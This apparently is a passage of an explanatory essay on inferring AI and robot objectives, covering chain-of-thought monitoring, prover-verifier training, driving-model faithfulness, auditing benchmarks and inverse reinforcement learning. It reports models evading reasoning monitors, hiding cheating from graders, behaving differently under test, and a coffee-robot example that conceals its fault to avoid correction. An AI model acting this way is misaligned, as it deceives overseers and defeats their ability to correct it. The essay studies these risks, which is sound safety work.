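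OpenAI points out that most of these findings come from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra respected safety restrictions more often than Sol in its alignment tests. This is only partly reassuring because, according to the system card, a model that can reshape its reasoning when it knows it is being monitored could lead evaluators to overestimate its alignment. Astra's better alignment results are therefore hard to interpret separately from its greater ability to control its written reasoning.

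### How training can spoil the text

Suppose a developer penalizes a model whenever it writes "Let's hack". The model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it, and the penalty doesn't distinguish between the two. The hand in front of the camera posed the same problem, except that here the judge is a monitor. Korbak and colleagues warn that training the reasoning text directly may make it a less faithful account of how models reach their decisions, citing a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and others at OpenAI.

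Indirect pressure could have the same effect. The same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good may change the reasoning too. People who rate answers may see the reasoning and be influenced by it. If developers fix every flaw a monitor finds and then train again, they may gradually select for reasoning in which the monitor finds nothing. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether companies should show users the chain of thought, because users could report problems, but companies would be under pressure to make the text look harmless.

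In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for safer training. Under these guidelines, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI had already disclosed that it broke this rule by accident in some training runs for recent models, giving graders access to the chain of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined the evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and its reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

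Keeping graders away from the text may not be enough. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. Models that are better at predicting text, the skill they learn in the first stage of training, also reason better without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

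Some changes in architecture also let models do more reasoning without writing it out. A looped Transformer, for example, passes information through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's use of this technique in Astra alarmed several safety experts. They were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

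In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that companies should compare their models by how well they predict text and use this to inform shared safety standards. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, companies would commit not to pass a certain level until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Pachocki evidently doesn't expect the present monitors to be good enough for much longer.

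Korbak and colleagues nevertheless advise against preserving monitorability regardless of the tradeoffs. Training a model's reasoning directly might make the model substantially safer, and a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange.

### Training solutions that people can check

An earlier project at OpenAI did train written reasoning to suit a reader. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, had language models write step-by-step solutions to grade-school math problems. They first rewarded a model only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct, were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in the model's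 training.

The remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which in the main example had a thousandth of the prover's computing power. The prover plays two roles. In its helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its sneaky role it should write wrong ones that do. Each round has two stages:

1. The researchers train a new verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
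2. They train the prover against that verifier.

In the version that worked best, the software compares the verifier's score for each solution with the average for that problem. Above-average solutions earn their score if they fit the role and lose it if they don't. All other solutions get −1. The scores in this example are invented.

| Solution | Verifier's score, relative to the average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
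|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and very convincing | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Wrong but fairly convincing | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −3 | −1 | −1 |

The third row pushes the helpful prover toward clarity, because a correct solution earns no extra reward if the verifier can't follow it. The sneaky role keeps the verifier from accepting any solution that sounds good, since each new verifier trains on the tricks that fooled the previous ones.

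Over the rounds, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and correct much more often, but still less often than those of the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. The sneaky prover's errors became subtler, and contractors caught fewer of them, though this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

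The game became unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, and the verifier did not become harder to fool when the two were the same size. The method also requires knowing the right answers during training. These exist for grade-school math, but it would be harder to label a robot's reasons as right or wrong.

More importantly for hidden objectives, a solution that is easy to check may not show how the model found its answer. Kirchner and colleagues themselves treat explaining a model's reasoning as a separate matter. They suggest that a model could reason freely in its chain of thought and then write a separate proof for the reader. That would fit OpenAI's later rule about graders, because training would shape only the proof, and a monitor could still read the untrained reasoning.

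### Robots that write before they move

Some robots now write out their reasoning too. They run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. For example, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 writes out its steps before it acts. The text helps an observer only if the robot then does what it wrote. *Do What You Say* (2025) uses the term "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" for a mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions, and proposes checking for this mismatch while the robot is operating.

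Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, studied this gap in models that drive cars. Their model describes the scene, justifies a maneuver, names the maneuver and then produces a path. If the path really depended on the text, changing "lane keeping" to "turn right" would make the car turn right. The researchers considered that test impractical to train on, so they checked whether each part agreed with what came before:

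- the description with the camera image
- the justification with the description
- the maneuver with the justification
- the path with the maneuver
- the path with the justification

A model whose path depends on its text should pass all five checks. But a model could also pass them by working out its path separately and writing text to match it, so passing doesn't prove that the text is faithful.

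Before training their own model, the researchers tested an existing one, Alpamayo, on 200 driving scenes, comparing a version trained with reinforcement learning to one without it. Reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse, which suggests that the path didn't depend much on the written reasoning.

They then trained a critic called Pinocchio to spot inconsistencies, and rewarded the driving model for satisfying the critic. The table shows results for about 20,000 scenes in Germany, after training on scenes from the United States. Trajectory error is the average distance from the path the human driver took.

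| What the training rewarded | Trajectory error | Passed all five checks | Path matched the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (starting model) | 6.12 | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Accurate paths | 4.17 | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Reasoning like an expert's | 4.28 | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Accurate paths and Pinocchio's approval | 4.32 | 61.4% | 71.1% |

The justifications from the model trained only for accurate paths would have misinformed a passenger about two times in five. Training with Pinocchio reduced this to less than one in three but made the paths about 4 percent less accurate.

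The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, both provided the labels that Pinocchio learned from and judged the final results. Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95 percent of cases, but the driving model could have learned to write what Gemini accepts. Rewarding the text also puts it under the direct pressure that Korbak and colleagues warn about. The higher scores could mean that the car's driving follows its reasoning more closely, or that its explanations fit the driving better after the fact.

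A test with unfamiliar hazards should help to separate these possibilities. Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to add dangers such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes, and checked whether each model recognized the hazard and changed its path because of it. The model trained with Pinocchio did so in 7.6 percent of scenes (about five), and a newer version of Alpamayo in 4.6 percent (about three). These counts are far too small to show a difference, although they describe the result as a 1.6-fold improvement.

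The models' written reasoning sometimes contradicted the paths they predicted. In one scene with a cyclist, the model trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down, then predicted a path in which the car sped up. Alpamayo wrote that it would yield, but its predicted path steered without braking. Someone watching a car follow either path would have seen it fail to slow, while a passenger who trusted the text would have expected it to slow down. The models only predicted paths from recorded or altered scenes and never drove, so it isn't known how often such mismatches would occur on the road.

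### Investigating a model from outside

An inspector who doubts a system's account of itself can investigate its behavior instead. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models for practicing this, each deliberately trained to have one of 14 behaviors, such as deferring too readily to the user, opposing AI regulation, or being secretly loyal to a country. The researchers used two techniques to instill each behavior and two levels of adversarial training, producing four models per behavior.

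The investigator is itself a language model. It questions the target over several turns, using whatever tools the researchers give it, and then predicts the hidden behavior. It succeeded most often with black-box tools, which use a model's responses without access to its internal numbers. This is encouraging for anyone judging a system from the outside, but the investigator had an advantage in this benchmark because every model it examined had a hidden behavior.

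Companies can give outside investigators access to far more than a model's responses. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that the four organizations will receive some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, such as source code, training data and versions of models saved during training. He welcomes this but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

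Goodfire will analyze the models' internals. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. They will test four claims: that training didn't encourage such behavior, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last claim depends on monitorability, which has declined in Astra, but testing the first three lets investigators look for a wrong objective even where the model's text doesn't reveal one. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence from them, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.

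## What the cases share and where they differ

Most of the nine cases use the same calculation, in which an observer infers a goal or objective from behavior. The cases differ most in who selects the behavior and in what people had to do with what they learned.

| Case | What the system conveys | Who chooses the evidence | Assumed observer | Does the system have a description of its objective? | What counted as success | Did anyone have to detect a wrong objective? |
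|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching arm | Its immediate goal | Planning software, which bends the path | Judges each goal by the cost of the path | Yes | Early, correct guesses | No |
| Corridors, shared control, task plans | A passing side, a guess or a goal | Planning software | The same, sometimes inattentive | Yes | Smoother passing, faster work, correct guesses | No |
| Simulated car | The weights in its objective | Teaching software, which picks situations | Infers weights and knows the features | Yes | Predicting the car's driving | No |
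| Grid-world robots | The ratios between weights | Teaching software, later guided by tests | Infers weights, corrected by test answers | Yes | Predicting paths | No |
| Decisive moments | What a learned policy does when it matters | Software that uses the policy's own values | None, for critical states and highlights | Usually not | Choosing the better policy, knowing when to take over | In part: people judged faulty policies |
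| Arms that explain | What they have learned or are unsure of | The robot names a feature, the person demonstrates | A teacher who neglects some features | Yes, but it is partly wrong | A better learned objective | In part: teachers knew there was a mistake |
| Deceptive motion | A false or unclear goal | Planning software | The same as for the reaching arm | Yes | Wrong guesses | No |
| Training on human judges | Whatever wins approval | The training process | A predictor fitted to people's choices | Not in readable form | High ratings | No: evaluators looked for wrong answers |
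| Written reasoning | Reasons for one decision | The model, as it writes | A monitor that reads the text | Unknown | Catching misbehavior | Yes, though software did most of it |

In the cases where the software had an exact description of its goal or objective, people only had to predict or guess correctly. Such a description was usually missing when someone had to find a fault. The Franka arm that named its uncertain feature comes closest to combining an exact description with a fault to find, because its learned weights were explicit and partly wrong. None of these studies tested, for example, whether well-chosen driving clips would alert people to a car with faulty weights.

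The modeled observers also have very little information. The general formula in the hallway study by Goyal and colleagues allows for context, such as a map or the robot's past behavior, but their controller uses only the list of possible intents and the cost of the robot's motion for each. The modeled observer would therefore treat a robot that had misled her before the same way as an unfamiliar one.

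### Different objectives behind the same behavior

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described a problem they called degeneracy, in which many objectives can make the same policy the best one. Suppose an owner sees the careful coffee robot go around a laptop, making its path one unit longer. All five objectives in the table fit what she saw.

| Objective | Weight on length | Weight on laptop | Detour adds 1 (seen) | Detour adds 2 | Detour adds 4 |
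|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | −1 | −3 | around | around | over |
| Doubled | −2 | −6 | around | around | over |
| Lenient | −1 | −1.5 | around | over | over |
| Strict | −1 | −5 | around | around | around |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | either | either | either |

The robot will always behave the same under the careful weights as under the doubled ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider this kind of ambiguity unproblematic, as well as the kind that comes from adding the same constant to every reward. The difference between the lenient and strict weights does matter, because they lead to different paths on larger tables, where the owner can tell them apart by watching the robot.

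Under the zero objective, all paths are equally good, so the objective is consistent with any behavior and can't be used to predict what the robot will do. A robot with this objective might go around the laptop today and over it tomorrow. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) therefore counts a robot as exactly aligned only if every policy that is best under its objective is also best under the person's. By this standard, the doubled robot is aligned with an owner who has the careful weights, but the zero robot isn't.

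Ng and Russell suggested choosing the objective under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Among the objectives in the table with a length weight of −1, that rule picks the strict one, which is wrong because the robot is careful.

An owner may not need to narrow the robot's objective down to one, however. Brown and Niekum gave up on teaching the exact objective and asked how much reward a learner would lose by acting on the one it inferred. They proved that the loss is zero for any objective in the behavior equivalence class of the teacher's whole policy, unless that objective rewards every state equally. Later work by Brown and colleagues also excludes objectives under which a right action ties with a wrong one. With that correction, the remaining ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the teacher's policy applies. It can still matter elsewhere,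 since an objective that fits everything the robot does on a small table may fail on a bigger one.

### Mistaking an error for an objective

The owner in this example took it for granted that the robot was acting correctly on its objective. If it might also make mistakes, she has to infer two things from one behavior:

policy = planner(objective)

The planner here is everything that turns an objective into action, including a faulty camera or bad judgment. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about machines that infer what people want, but a person watching a machine has the same problem.

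Their example is a hand of poker. Alice has three kings and two tens, which loses only if Bob holds the other two tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and be calling because, given the odds, his hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The call is consistent with both objectives, even though they are exact opposites.

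Suppose the coffee robot passes over a black laptop. It may be the hasty robot, or the careful one with a camera that can't pick out black objects. The owner could try a silver laptop, and if the robot goes around it, a faulty camera seems likely. But a robot with a perfect camera and an objective that penalizes passing over only silver laptops would take the same path on every table. The owner doesn't need to know which explanation is true to predict how the robot behaves now, but she does if something changes. After a camera upgrade, for example, the careful robot would start going around black laptops and the other would not.

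Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behavior and any objective, some planner turns the objective into the behavior. This is true because a planner could ignore the objective and always produce that behavior. So even someone who could predict an agent perfectly would learn nothing about its objective without assuming something about its planner.

They show that preferring the simplest explanation, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, doesn't help either. One of the simplest explanations combines a zero objective with a planner that ignores it. Another uses an objective that rewards exactly the actions the agent takes. Reversing both the true objective and the planner, so that the planner picks the worst action under the opposite objective, gives an explanation about as simple as the true one.

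The reversed explanation could describe a real robot. If a programmer makes one sign error in the laptop weight and another in how the planner uses it, the errors cancel and the robot avoids laptops. If a colleague later corrects only the planner, the robot will seek them out.

These proofs hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true explanation of human behavior is more complex than the empty ones. They argue that a true explanation would have to include every detail of people's biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

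A robot's owner is in a better position than Alice's opponent, because engineers can test the robot's camera separately and have often written its planner. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly suggest that anyone who could read Alice's algorithm would see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behavior. They warn that this works only if the algorithm's variables mean what their names suggest. That is usually a safe assumption for a planner that engineers wrote, but not for a large neural network.

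They also point out that people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. People must therefore share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behavior. It isn't clear that people share such assumptions about robots, given that five people had five different ideas of how HERB would reach for a bottle.

### When nobody has written the objective down

The software that picked clips of the simulated car could teach the car's real weights only because the researchers had set those weights. The lessons about the grid robots also depended on known weights. In the driving study, Huang and colleagues argue that an objective captures a robot's trade-offs whether engineers wrote it or the robot learned it. This is true of only some robots that learn.

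The Franka arm's learned weights were explicit, even where they were wrong. By contrast, training a policy network by trial and error adjusts the numbers in the network until its behavior earns a high reward, but the finished network need not contain the formula for that reward.

Suppose a company trains a coffee robot this way, using the careful weights, on tables where the laptop is always on the left. The network may learn to swing right every time, which earns as much reward in training as avoiding laptops would. The company then gives the careful weights to its teaching software. If the software computes the best path for those weights, customers will see a simulated robot go around laptops on either side, though the real one always swings right. If the software instead films the real robot on tables like those in training, customers will still wrongly conclude that it avoids laptops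 on either side.

The company could try to infer the weights from the network's behavior, but several objectives may fit that behavior, and some of it may be mistaken. The network may also have no single objective, since a learned policy can make different trade-offs in different situations.

Brown and colleagues show that alignment is easier to verify when the objective is explicit. If the robot acts on a weighted sum of features that the person also uses, and she can state her own weights, she can verify exact alignment by asking one question about the robot's weights. If she can only ask what the robot would do in particular situations, exact verification is impossible. Even if the robot answers correctly, she can't be sure that it would choose the same action if she asked again.

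Some methods don't require a written objective. The search for critical states by Huang and colleagues, for example, works even on networks that nobody can interpret. The company could also run its robot on many tables and compare each path with the one the careful weights predict. If the paths differ, either the weights describe the robot inaccurately or the robot has made an error. The company should tell customers in both cases. This is a good check, but it would reveal the fault in this robot only if some of the tables had a laptop on the right.

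### Who controls what the robot shows

A robot with a wrong objective can still show people that objective accurately. Suppose the hasty coffee robot has a separate communication module that reads the robot's weights and chooses examples the same way the simulated car's software does. That method doesn't depend on whether the weights are good, so the module would choose an example with a laptop on the table and show the robot carrying coffee straight over it.

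Suppose the robot's objective also determines which examples it shows, and its software can predict the owner's reaction. The robot will encounter a laptop on 100 future trips. If the owner sees it pass over a laptop, she will have its weights corrected, and it will then take the long route on all 100 trips. Under the hasty weights, a short route scores −1 and a long route scores −2.

| Demonstration | Owner's response | Future trips with a laptop | Total under the hasty weights |
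|---|---|---|---|
| Table with a laptop | Has the weights corrected | 100 long routes | −200 |
| Empty table | Leaves the robot alone | 100 short routes | −100 |

The software chooses the empty table. Nobody has programmed it to deceive, and everything it shows is true. It hides the fault because it scores the future using the robot's current weights, and a correction would lower that score.

The robots in the teaching experiments could not have done this, because a separate program with a fixed score picked their examples. But a system can end up hiding its faults without predicting anyone's reaction. In deceptive inflation, training on people's approval can have a similar effect.

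An owner might be suspicious of an empty table if they know that a candid module would choose the most informative one. A robot that could predict this suspicion would put a laptop on the table and go around it.

The owner is better protected if she chooses the situations herself. Brown and colleagues compare their approach to a driving test, in which the examiner asks the questions. They prove that two test environments are enough to verify approximate alignment across infinitely many environments with the same states and objective, provided the examiner can construct any test environment and see the robot's entire policy in it. The proof assumes that the robot acts on the same objective everywhere, so it doesn't cover a robot that recognizes a test and behaves differently in it.

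Engineers can also keep the communication module separate from the robot's objective and never train it on owners' reactions. They could then test the module by loading weights they know are bad and checking that it reveals the fault. This seems the strongest safeguard for robots with explicit weights, but it can't be used on a network without explicit weights.

### Recognizing that an objective is wrong

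A person who understands a robot's objective still has to compare it with what she wants. Huang and colleagues, whose method shows users a robot's critical states, assume that the user is an expert at the task. They acknowledge that this may not hold for complex tasks, and that their method places a significant mental burden on the user.

A user's expertise at the task may not be enough if she is wrong about the robot. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) describes a user who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. She expects good tea leaves but doesn't mention them. She imagines the robot climbing a ladder to fetch them from the cupboard, not knowing that it can't climb ladders. The robot's quickest plan is to use some poor leaves left at the bottom of the cupboard.

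Making the robot's goal readable would not help her. If the robot announced that its goal was to make a cup of tea, that would be true and exactly what she had asked for. She would approve, still picturing tea made with the good leaves.

Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that asking the user whether tea is really all she wants would fail too, because what she left out reflects her beliefs about the task. She would never think to specify that tea needs water, for example. But she could easily answer if the robot asked whether she would mind tea made without it. Their software therefore asks about single outcomes, and works out which ones to ask about in three steps:

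1. It takes a plan that the user has suggested and simulates it using her beliefs about the robot. This gives a list of everything she expects to be true at the end, including the good leaves but also the use of the ladder. Whatever she wants must be on this list.
2. If the robot can bring about everything on the list, it does so without asking anything.
3. If not, it asks about one item at a time, starting with those whose answers should be most informative, until it finds a plan that is certain to satisfy her or learns that there isn't one.

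In the tea example, the software asked 4.2 questions on average. It found a satisfactory plan without asking anything in 13 of 25 standard planning problems. In block-stacking problems, it asked almost as many questions as a program that asks about every item. The researchers simulated the users, who always answered correctly. They also gave the software full knowledge of what each user believed about the robot, which a real robot would have to estimate.

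The approach is promising because people can often recognize a bad outcome even if they couldn't have found the gap in the objective. The hasty robot's owner might not notice that its list of weights has no entry for laptops, but she would probably object if the robot asked to carry coffee over hers. But a robot can ask only about outcomes that its software represents, so one with no concept of leaf quality would never ask about the tea.

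Formal tests of value alignment let software make the comparison instead. Brown and colleagues used people's preferences between pairs of car trajectories to build such a test for a robot. The test was up to 100 percent accurate with simulated preferences but 72 percent accurate with real ones in a pilot study. Such a test can only be as good as the preferences it is built from, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's answers about their own values changed with the order of the questions.
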